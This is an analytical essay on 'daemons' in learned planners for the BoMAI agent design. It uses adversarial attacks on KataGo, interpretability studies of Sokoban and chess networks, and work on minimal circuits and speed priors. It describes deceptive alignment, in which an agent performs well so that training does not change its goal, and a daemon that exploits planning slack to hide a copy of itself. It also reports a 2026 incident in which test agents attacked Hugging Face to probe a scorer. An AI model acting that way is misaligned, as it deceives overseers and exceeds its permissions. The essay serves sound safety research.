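A daemon that influences the choice and has its own goal $U$ can pick the member of this set with the highest $U$, giving up at most $\varepsilon$ of reward.

Suppose the operator asks BoMAI to design a sensor for water quality, and the planner considers three answers. The figures are invented.

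| Plan | Predicted reward for the episode | Value to the daemon |
|---|---|---|
| A: a good design with simple control software | 9.000 | 0 |
| B: the same design with slightly longer software that hides a copy of the daemon | 8.998 | 60 |
| C: the same as B, but the sensor also needs a permanent internet connection | 8.900 | 100 |

The daemon achieves its goal only after the operator has left the room and somebody has built the sensor. The episode is over by then, so none of this affects the reward. The benign model predicts all three rewards correctly. B and C score lower only because the operator likes them slightly less.

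An exact planner picks A. A planner with a tolerance of 0.01 may return A or B, and a daemon would make it return B, losing 0.02% of the reward. With a tolerance of 0.2, the daemon would choose C, losing about 1%.

Some of the problem remains even at $\varepsilon=0$. If the operator liked A and B equally, the exact planner would give them the same value. Cohen and colleagues specify that ties are "broken arbitrarily". This is safe enough with a rule like alphabetical order, which isn't aimed at any outcome outside. But if a trained network broke the ties, a daemon in it could choose B without reducing the expected reward. Exact ties may be common when actions consist of text. An answer with 100 places where either of two words would do has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, versions that may all earn the same reward.

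Choosing at random within the tolerance is much less worrying than letting a daemon choose. If one eligible plan in 10,000 releases a copy of the daemon, a random planner picks such a plan about once in 10,000 episodes, while a daemon can pick one in the first episode.

With this slack, BoMAI's reward result weakens only slightly, since in the limit the agent's reward falls short of the mentor's by at most $\varepsilon$. The selected model also still becomes benign. But a benign model no longer implies an unambitious agent, because something other than reward decides between the plans in $\Pi_\varepsilon$. Nor does $\varepsilon$ bound the harm, because the reward does not measure harm outside the room.

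Christiano suggested assuming some property of a practical planner, and that property must include more than near-optimality. The planner's departures from the best plan must also be unrelated to outside effects, which is much harder to establish for a trained network.

Better planning reduces the slack slowly. Suppose the total reward of a single simulation has a standard deviation of 1. If the values of A and B differ by 0.002, a planner needs about two million simulations of each to tell them apart with a margin of two standard errors. Halving the difference quadruples the number of simulations needed.

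The argument shows what a daemon in the planner could do, but not that one would arise. The daemon would need a goal that concerns the outside world, and training on predicted reward does not directly select for one. Training also slightly favours networks without such a daemon, since they receive 0.002 more reward per episode, though noise in the rewards makes this pressure weak. The daemon would have to represent enough of the outside world to tell B from A. BoMAI's prior does not prevent this, because its memory penalty applies only to world-models, so a planning network can represent as much of the outside world as its capacity allows. The daemon would also have to be able to plan, and experiments are needed to find out whether networks learn to do this internally.

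### Letting a proof decide

Marcus Hutter's AIXI*tl* is a computable version of AIXI that uses proof instead of search and training. It considers all programs up to $l$ bits long and runs each for at most $t$ computation steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its own policy's value. A program is eligible only if a proof shows that it never overestimates its policy's true expected reward. The eligible program with the highest estimate controls the next action. As Veness and colleagues put it, the agent maximises a provable lower bound on the true value. AIXI*tl* is still impractical, since with $l=100$ it would have to run about $10^{30}$ programs before every action.

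This design prevents any program from gaining control by overstating its reward, such as by claiming 9.5 when its plan will earn 8.998. But a proof about reward does not cover how a program chooses among equally good plans. If one program proposes A, another proposes B, and both prove a claim of 8.99, they tie, and the proofs give no reason to reject B.

B can also win outright if A's value is hard to analyse. Suppose the best available proof for A establishes a value of only 8.990, while the program behind B comes with a proof of 8.998. AIXI*tl* then gives control to B, although A would earn more. The slack here is the difference between a plan's value and the value that can be proved for it, so a daemon benefits if the values of its plans are easy to prove.

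The example also shows that a planner can contain a daemon without any training process. AIXI*tl* runs every program within its limits, so any daemon that is short and fast enough is already among them. To exclude B, the designers would need proofs about effects outside the room as well as about reward, which would require a formal description of those effects.

### Overrated plans

A planner can also choose badly when no part of it has a goal. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each contains an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest positive error. On average, it overrates this plan by about 3.2 standard deviations, even though the average error over all the plans is zero. With ten plans the figure is 1.5, and with a million it is 4.9.

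If the plans differ in true value, the top-rated plan's high estimate partly reflects real quality. When the true values vary as much as the errors do, the top-rated of 1,000 plans is overrated by about 2.3 standard deviations instead of 3.2. Real errors are also seldom independent, since a model that is wrong about one plan will probably be wrong about similar ones, and this usually reduces the overestimate.

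Exact planning offers no protection, because it considers the most plans and so finds the largest errors. A weaker search that considered only ten plans would be less affected, so replacing exhaustive planning with a rough substitute can make an agent safer in this respect.

The resulting failures can resemble the work of a daemon, since the agent confidently does something strange that its designers did not want. One way to tell them apart is to compare predicted with actual reward. An overrated plan earns less than the model predicted, so experience is evidence against the model that overrated it. Plan B earns exactly the predicted 8.998, so the comparison would miss it. The comparison would also catch a daemon that works by inflating values, unless the daemon stayed within the slack.

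### The attacks on KataGo

The best evidence about the weaknesses of a learned planner comes from Go. The program KataGo searches using the exact rules of the game, so its blunders come from its network and its limited search, not from a false model of the game. It is also far stronger than any human, which makes it a good test of whether high average performance leaves little to exploit.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The adversary also used tree search, but it predicted its opponent's moves from KataGo's policy output, whereas an ordinary Go program models its opponent as a copy of itself. As its win rate rose, the adversary moved from early, weak versions of KataGo to stronger ones, and then to ones that searched more.

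The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. After Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

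Repeating the training against the modified program produced an adversary with a different strategy, which induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of a game it goes on to lose, and often drops only one move before the capture. This adversary won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo playing without search. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

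Extra search helped KataGo less than one might expect. With 4,096 visits per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans, the modified program lost 95.7% of games. The original version lost 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Without further training, the adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%.

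KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The existing adversary soon won almost no games. After more training against the updated program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the second, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn over nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They suspected that the convolutional design might have caused the misjudged rings. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences.

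| Defended program | New attack | KataGo-style search, visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
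| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks take more effort, and in one case more search nearly stopped the attack. Each defended program also learned to resist the attacks it had trained against, but this resistance did not carry over well to small variations that a human can handle easily, such as a different arrangement of stones inside the ring. Since changing the network's design did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program mostly plays opponents that share its blind spots.

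The adversary in these experiments was not a daemon. People built it on purpose, and it attacked from outside by choosing the positions that KataGo faced. The experiments do not suggest that KataGo's network contains anything that would exploit the network's weaknesses, but they do bear on the slack argument. Judging by ordinary games, KataGo's choices appear close to the best available, yet its estimate of the outcome is almost completely wrong in some positions that a competent amateur would reach. An average over normal play is therefore a poor guide to the value of $\varepsilon$ in the situations an adversary would select, and a daemon inside the planner might have far more slack than a fraction of a percent of the reward.

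Search does not reliably remove these errors either, because it relies on the network to choose what to explore and to evaluate what it finds. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust Go program, since defending against any one known attack takes little computation. But over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

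## Evidence from trained networks on learned planning and unintended goals

A daemon in a learned planner would need both an internal search and a goal that differs from the training objective. Researchers have mostly looked for them in different networks, and the evidence for internal search is much more detailed.

### When training favours a learned optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues ask where the work of optimisation takes place. Training can produce rules of thumb that a network applies directly, or it can produce a search procedure that the network runs afresh in each situation. They measure optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still in contention. Suppose training supplies $P$ bits and the environment contains $N$ situations, each needing a policy of its own. A search that contributes $x$ bits in every situation takes $f(x)$ bits of training to build, and the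 remaining bits go into tuning, spread over the $N$ situations. Training then favours

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

If $P=10{,}000$ and, purely for illustration, $f(x)=x^2$, then with 10 situations the best $x$ is 5 and tuning supplies about 998 bits per situation, so the network consists almost entirely of rules of thumb. With 100 situations, search supplies 50 bits per situation and tuning supplies 75. With 200, all the training goes into the search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its assumption that situations have nothing in common is extreme, since a rule learned in one chess position usually helps in others.

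A preference for short programs also favours learned search procedures. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more bits than a general procedure for solving mazes, so training might find the general procedure even if it used only one maze. But gradient descent, like other local searches, can reach a search procedure only if the unfinished versions already improve performance. This is easier in large networks and in networks that can store intermediate results.

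Training a system to predict people may also favour learned optimisers. People pursue goals, so the system has to reason about optimisation, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could reuse the same mechanisms to optimise. This matters for BoMAI because a learned version of its world-model would have to predict a human operator.

They also suggested that a hard-coded search, such as Monte Carlo tree search, leaves less for a learned search to contribute. They reported no experiments testing these ideas, partly because "optimiser" has no precise general definition and researchers could not interpret networks well enough to tell whether they contained one.

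### Proxy goals and deceptive alignment

A learned optimiser has a proxy goal if it pursues something that merely accompanied reward in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe one cleaning robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, and another that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner. Both clean well in training. After training, the first might scatter dust to sweep it up again, and the second might vacuum the soil out of a plant pot.

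Proxies have an advantage in training because there are many of them and they are often simpler than the intended goal. They also save computation, which is how Wei Dai explains why evolution gave humans subgoals instead of the goal of fitness itself.

Training may fail to remove a proxy goal even when the data reveal what produces the reward. Suppose a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the reward arrives when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that values button presses behaves exactly like one that values light, and training selects agents by their behaviour.

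Deceptive alignment is a different failure, in which the learned optimiser knows the training objective but has another goal, and performs well so that training will not change that goal. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, while the agent's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training can modify the agent only after each of the first two episodes. If the agent goes to B at once, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

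This behaviour requires three conditions:

- the optimiser's goal extends beyond the next change to its parameters;
- it can model the training objective and the fact that training selects for it;
- it expects the threat of modification to end.

Hubinger and colleagues do not know what would produce such a long-lasting goal, but they think it is most likely to arise when good performance requires planning across episodes. BoMAI's reward covers a single episode, so training a network on that reward would not require a longer-term goal, but it would not penalise one either as long as the network behaved well.

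In Paul Christiano's terms, an optimiser with a proxy goal is close to an upstream daemon, and a deceptively aligned one is a downstream daemon.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss training a model only to predict reward and using a hard-coded search to choose actions, one remedy that resembles a practical BoMAI. Training then favours accurate predictions, even where a false prediction would have led to better behaviour. They point out that the training data still do not determine what the model predicts in unfamiliar situations.

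### A planner inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), that learned to play it well from reward alone. The network has no separate world-model and no built-in search. Its layers hold grids of numbers that match the board, and the standard version updates them three times before each move. Showing it the opening position ten times before it moved gave it more time to compute and raised its solve rate by 4.7%. A planner would benefit from extra time, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might too.

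In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in the activations of a DRC network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the activations at individual squares. One kind predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

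Across the whole board, the predicted directions form connected routes that grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some routes change after reaching a dead end. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

The researchers then altered the agent's plans in levels they built with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed the activations on the short route by adding the pattern that the probes associate with never using a square. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction the agent had to move to follow it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

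| Route altered | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes in the first layer is fairly weak, but overall the interventions show that the agent acts on these routes. The routes also became readable at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra time.

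Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan can be read without probes. The DRC's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of them store the future paths of the boxes or the agent. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 path channels, to match the number of other channels, still reduced it by 41.3%. Changing the box-path channels made the agent take a different action chosen by the researchers in 86.3% of cases.

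Taufeeque and colleagues also traced much of the planning algorithm in the network's weights. Small filters extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles create negative values, which the same filters carry back along the path, deleting its last few steps so that another route can form. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when the researchers made these filters 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

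This is strong evidence that training on reward alone can produce a planner. It is less clear whether the planner meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The paths lead to the targets because some filters start them there. That is a kind of goal, but much more limited than a score that could rank any plan. The network's grid also suits the game unusually well. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a differently built Sokoban network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

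### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in the style of AlphaZero. Its policy network normally guides a tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. Without search, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It learned from the results of searches guided by an earlier version, so it is a real example of replacing a search with a learned policy.

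The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker one does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes the knight, and White mates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

They tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activations of one square in one layer from the second run into the first. When they did this to the square where the player's second move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, excluding the square where the first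 move lands and the squares altered in the position.

They also found a component called an attention head that often carries information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. Setting the single number that controls this transfer to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped these heads from passing on the consequences of the second move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A simple probe identified where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, against 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

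Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers several move sequences and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

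Leela's designers built its network to work inside a tree search, yet the network still learned to look ahead. Hard-coding a search therefore offers limited reassurance, because the network guiding the search may also learn to plan. This result does not refute Hubinger and colleagues, who claimed only that hard-coded search might reduce the benefit of learned search.

### Goals that come apart from the reward

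The standard example of an unintended goal comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Their skill at getting past obstacles had carried over to the new levels, but they appeared to pursue a goal the designers had not intended, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

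Failures of skill and failures of goal are harder to distinguish in agents that set their own intermediate targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such an agent has to judge whether it can reach a target before pursuing it. A mistake about its own abilities can therefore lead it to pursue the wrong target.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines which training objectives allow the kind of failure seen in CoinRun. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one of 1,000 training levels, and an agent that ignores it there loses a reward of 1. The agent's average reward is then only 0.001 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore keep this agent, much as a search based on average loss may keep a model with a rare trigger.

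The alternative is to train on regret, which is the best reward achievable in a level minus the reward the agent gets. Minimax training tries to minimise the agent's worst expected regret. In the example, the agent's regret is 1 whenever the coin has moved, so a tolerance of 0.01 excludes that agent. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In randomly generated grid worlds, standard training on random levels produced misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the minimax policy.

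This would help against a proxy that loses a lot of reward in some level that training can generate, but it would do little against a daemon that exploits slack in BoMAI's planning. In the water-sensor example, the plan that hid a copy of the daemon had a regret of only 0.002.

### Agents that go after their scorer

An ideal reward maximiser would tamper with its scoring system if that raised its reward, so tampering does not by itself show that an agent has acquired a goal of its own. Cohen and colleagues expect AIXI to seize control of its reward signal eventually. Their argument does not require a daemon, because the fault is in the objective that the designers chose.

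An incident in July 2026 shows why the distinction matters. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

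This was a serious failure of control, but a system that cared only about its score would also have had reason to study the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments to gain information for the others, which fits that explanation less well because an agent concerned only with its own score would normally avoid such risks. However, METR also reports that some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. The evidence about motives is also imperfect because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse a very large number of records.

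| System | If it can alter its scorer | If a proxy and the reward come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reward maximiser | Does so if this raises its reward | Follows the reward |
| Learned optimiser with a proxy goal | Does so only if this serves the proxy | Follows the proxy |
| Deceptively aligned optimiser | May do so to avoid modification | Follows the reward while it expects modification, then its own goal |

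Tampering therefore does not distinguish a reward maximiser from a deceptively aligned optimiser. An agent that knowingly gives up reward for something else would be better evidence of a daemon, especially if it does so once it believes that training can no longer change it. The two problems also need different remedies, because BoMAI's sealed room and short episodes remove a reward maximiser's reasons to seek power outside the room but would not remove those of a daemon whose goal lies outside it.

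### Whether learned rules of thumb add up to an optimiser

These results leave room for doubt that training produces goal-directed optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's behavioural objective, which an observer can infer from its actions, from its mesa-objective, which it uses in an internal search. The CoinRun agents show an unintended behavioural objective, but a simple habit of running to the right would explain their behaviour, so the result does not show that they have a mesa-objective. There is good evidence that the Sokoban network plans internally, but no sign in these experiments that its plans serve anything other than the intended goal.

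Finding a search inside a network also does not show that the search controls the network's behaviour. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues and read off the move it would choose after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead remained in these puzzles. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move.

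The researchers attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The adjustment probably does more than stop the network from overriding correct moves it had already found, because it also solved 34.4% of a separate set of puzzles that no layer had solved before. Still, the preference did not come from the training target, which would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues also cite work that found networks doing arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb rather than the general algorithm one might have expected.

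These findings are evidence against the idea that a single search with a single goal controls everything a network does. They are less reassuring about safety, since Leela's tendency to choose quiet moves shows that a learned planner can consistently depart from its training objective without an internal optimiser that aims to do so. KataGo's misjudgement of rings is a similar case. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether an internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal. A collection of rules of thumb could therefore conceivably do some of what people fear from a daemon, though it would be less likely to wait for an opportunity or adapt a plan to a new situation.

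None of these systems approximates an agent that anyone has proved safe. Leela's policy network comes closest in structure, because it is a learned replacement for a search that uses the exact rules of chess. But chess search has no proof of safety that could fail to carry over to the network. The network can also only choose chess moves, so these experiments could not have revealed a goal about anything beyond the board.

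## Whether penalising computation removes daemons

A daemon that performs well only as a means to another goal has to solve the problem, work out that solving it serves that goal, and keep checking whether it is time to stop. A selection rule that penalises computation might therefore select a model that simply solves the problem. Such a rule would be convenient because counting steps is much easier than determining a network's goals.

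### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

Christiano posed a simple version of this idea in *Open question*. He asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to a given accuracy, can be a daemon. A boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which combines bits by a rule such as AND or OR.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit can't contain a daemon. If a circuit contains a reasoner that considers whether it should predict well and concludes that it should, one could replace the gates that do this reasoning with the answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and could never decide to stop predicting well, so the original was not the smallest. Christiano also argued that some gates in the daemon must compute the prediction, and that these gates form a smaller circuit inside the larger one.

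Both arguments assume that the useful work can be separated from the scheming, but the same gates might do both. In Christiano's extreme case, cryptographic scrambling hides what each part of the daemon's circuit does. No efficient procedure could turn such a circuit into a smaller one that still works, which rules out the most obvious kind of proof. One commenter correctly replied that a smaller circuit only has to exist, even if nobody can find it efficiently, but this leaves open how to prove that one exists.

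Christiano did not think the answer would matter much in itself, because nearly all practical learning methods strongly favour simple descriptions. Many neural networks, for example, use the same parameters in many places, which shortens the description without reducing the number of operations. He chose the question because it seemed easier than the practical ones and might lead to useful concepts.

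### What it means for a circuit to contain a daemon

The conjecture also lacks a definition of a daemon. One participant in the discussion considered saying that a circuit contains a daemon if it optimises more than the problem requires, but then gave a counterexample. Suppose the task is to predict a skilled agent that does something random 5% of the time. The smallest good predictor leaves out the noise, since storing it would take extra gates. Its output then serves the agent's goals better than the agent's own behaviour, although nothing has gone wrong.

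Another difficulty is that the problem itself may contain an agent. Even the smallest circuit that can simulate any Turing machine for a fixed number of steps will simulate a schemer if its input describes one. One reply was that the conjecture would have to be limited to "generic" problems, which have no goal-directed reasoning built in. This restriction would exclude the most important case for BoMAI, because its world-model has to predict a human operator.

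A daemon may also be able to act on a preference without using any extra computation. One commenter imagined a small program that finds a short route through a set of cities by trying every route. If several routes are equally good, the order in which the program tries them decides which one it returns. A daemon that wanted the traveller to visit a particular city first could make the program try those routes first. The program would be no slower, so a penalty on running time could not remove the preference.

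### Hubinger's construction

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit can behave deceptively, because it may need to learn. A circuit that has to handle many tasks of the form "classify this image according to these training examples" could store a finished policy for each task, or contain one learning algorithm that finds a policy for whichever task it receives. If each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and the learning algorithm takes a million, the learning algorithm is smaller than all the stored policies together once there are more than 1,000 tasks.

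Hubinger assumes that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit with good enough average performance searches for a policy and then runs it. He also assumes that for at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be the expected reward of circuit $\pi$ on task $i$. The circuit in question is the smallest one for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i(\pi)\;\ge\;r$$

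where $r$ is the required performance. Now merge the tasks into one, which begins by drawing one of the $n$ tasks at random and then proceeds exactly as that task would. Its expected reward is the same average, so the same circuit is the smallest one that reaches $r$. Whenever the draw selects the bad task, this circuit finds a deceptive policy and runs it. A minimal circuit for a single task can therefore behave deceptively.

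The circuit has no hostile goal of its own, but the search that uses the least computation doesn't necessarily find the policy that uses the least computation. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a search method, FAST, that can illustrate it. In phase $i$, FAST runs every program $p$ of up to $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, where $|p|$ is the program's length, so shorter programs get more time. The first $k$ phases together take $2^{k+1}(k-1)+2$ steps.

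Suppose an honest policy is 20 bits long and runs in 100 steps, while a treacherous one is 15 bits long and runs in 1,000 steps. The search reaches the treacherous policy in phase 25, after at most 1.6 billion steps, and the honest one in phase 27, after at most 7.0 billion. The honest policy saves 900 steps each time it runs, so a penalty on total computation would favour the longer search only if the agent used the policy about six million times.

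One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other property. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit performs a search. It needs only that a minimal circuit for some set of tasks misbehaves on one of them. The converse holds trivially, because a set may contain a single task. The construction therefore shows that two open questions are equivalent, and the case for deception depends entirely on the assumptions. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than his use of it, but said that the assumptions are plausible because of the story about search.

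A critic doubted this account, arguing that if minimality removes a daemon's unnecessary reasoning, it should also remove an unnecessary search and leave only the result. Hubinger replied that he would be surprised if anything could find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function faster than a method like gradient descent. The critic accepted that a table of answers would not work for infinitely many functions, but still expected good direct rules of thumb to be faster than learning.

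The choice of penalty affects this dispute. A penalty on circuit size counts every gate, whether or not a particular input needs it, so it penalises large tables heavily. A program can store a large table and read only one entry, so a penalty on running time alone penalises tables little and gives learning less of an advantage over them.

### Attempts to pass the penalty on

A commenter on Christiano's question found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, but asked whether the search for minimal circuits ever causes deception itself, or whether the cause is always some other search inside the circuit. If the search for minimal circuits is safe, the designers might be able to reward inner searches for using the same method.

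*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several attempts to find a search that favours fast programs and would itself be chosen by such a search. One models the inner search as a procedure that starts with a single program, runs it for a step, adds a second, runs both for a step, and so on. Changing how many steps the search runs before adding programs changes how strongly it favours speed over simplicity. But the model behaved too discontinuously to provide much insight.

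The review also reports Paul Colognese's argument that designers should penalise average rather than maximum running time. If the hardest input takes 1,000 steps and a typical one takes 300, a limit on the maximum leaves 700 spare steps on a typical input, which a daemon could use to scheme. A penalty on the average counts those steps against the program. However, a program that keeps information between episodes can reduce this penalty by reusing earlier work. If it makes a plan in a million steps and reuses it over a million episodes, the plan adds only one step per episode to the average.

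### Taylor's argument about immune systems

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Taylor argued that an ideal agent can learn whatever its subagents know, so a daemon has no advantage. One commenter explained why this might fail for an efficient agent. Suppose an exact method takes $2^n$ steps and an opaque approximation takes $n^2$. At $n=100$, the exact method takes about $10^{30}$ steps and the approximation takes 10,000. The agent has good reason to use the approximation, but checking it for a small bias might take as long as running the exact method.

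Taylor's example was a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among simple programs called traders. A trader can have the result of a calculation before the inductor does, and the inductor can get it only from the trader's bets.

Taylor's later argument, that efficient agents would have an immune system against daemons, starts from this difficulty. She models an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top and subagents pursuing subgoals at each level below. Any subagent may end up with a slightly different goal and become a daemon. If such daemons took over the agent, they would need subagents too, so they would have to have defences of their own or lose control to other daemons in turn. Unless this continues for ever, it ends with an agent whose defences work. Taylor concludes that at least one kind of defence is compatible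 with maximal efficiency, since any rival would need something similar.

One objection was that it may well be "daemons all the way down". An agent could accept the risk that its own daemons will overthrow it if it has an equal chance of overthrowing the agent above it, because it would then gain as much on average as it loses. A daemon could build defences to try to keep its gains without the risk, but defences use resources, so in a sufficiently competitive system it would lose to daemons without them.

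The same commenter thought that the overhead from defences, even if it grows with the agent's complexity, probably grows too slowly to be a serious practical problem. Taylor's figure of 10% more resources per level supports this. If each subagent directs ten others, a million subagents need about six levels and 1.8 times the resources, and a trillion need about twelve levels and 3.1 times the resources. But this factor grows without limit, so a proof that the agent is as efficient as possible, up to a constant factor, would fail.

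Another commenter expected that a well-built mind would not develop sophisticated daemons, and noted that the brain's visual system never seems to try to take over. This is a fair challenge to the argument's first step, because a subsystem with a narrow task may not need a goal.

Even if Taylor is right, her conclusion does not settle Christiano's question. He called his question an easier version of the problem because the smallest circuit can already contain every fact that its designers would otherwise have to extract from a daemon. An agent that has to discover those facts while running lacks this advantage.

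### Penalties on length, time and memory

The universal prior penalises only program length. If the sum runs over all programs that output the record $x$, its value is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\to x}2^{-|p|}$$

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior in 2002 as a computable alternative. It draws on the phases of FAST and favours programs that produce the record early. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it is equal to

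$$S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x)\asymp\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to output $x$. They propose a variant that counts length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Under $S_{Kt}$, records that take more than a million steps to compute together have at most a millionth of the prior probability. BoMAI's prior instead multiplies a model's weight by $\beta$ for each cell of memory the model can use during an episode.

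The table converts each penalty into bits.

| Prior | Ten more bits of program | Trying $2^{100}$ plans one by one | Filling a million memory cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, $M$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed prior, $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ | 20 | at least 100 | at least 20 |
| Variant, $S_{Kt}$ | 10 | at least 100 | at least 20 |
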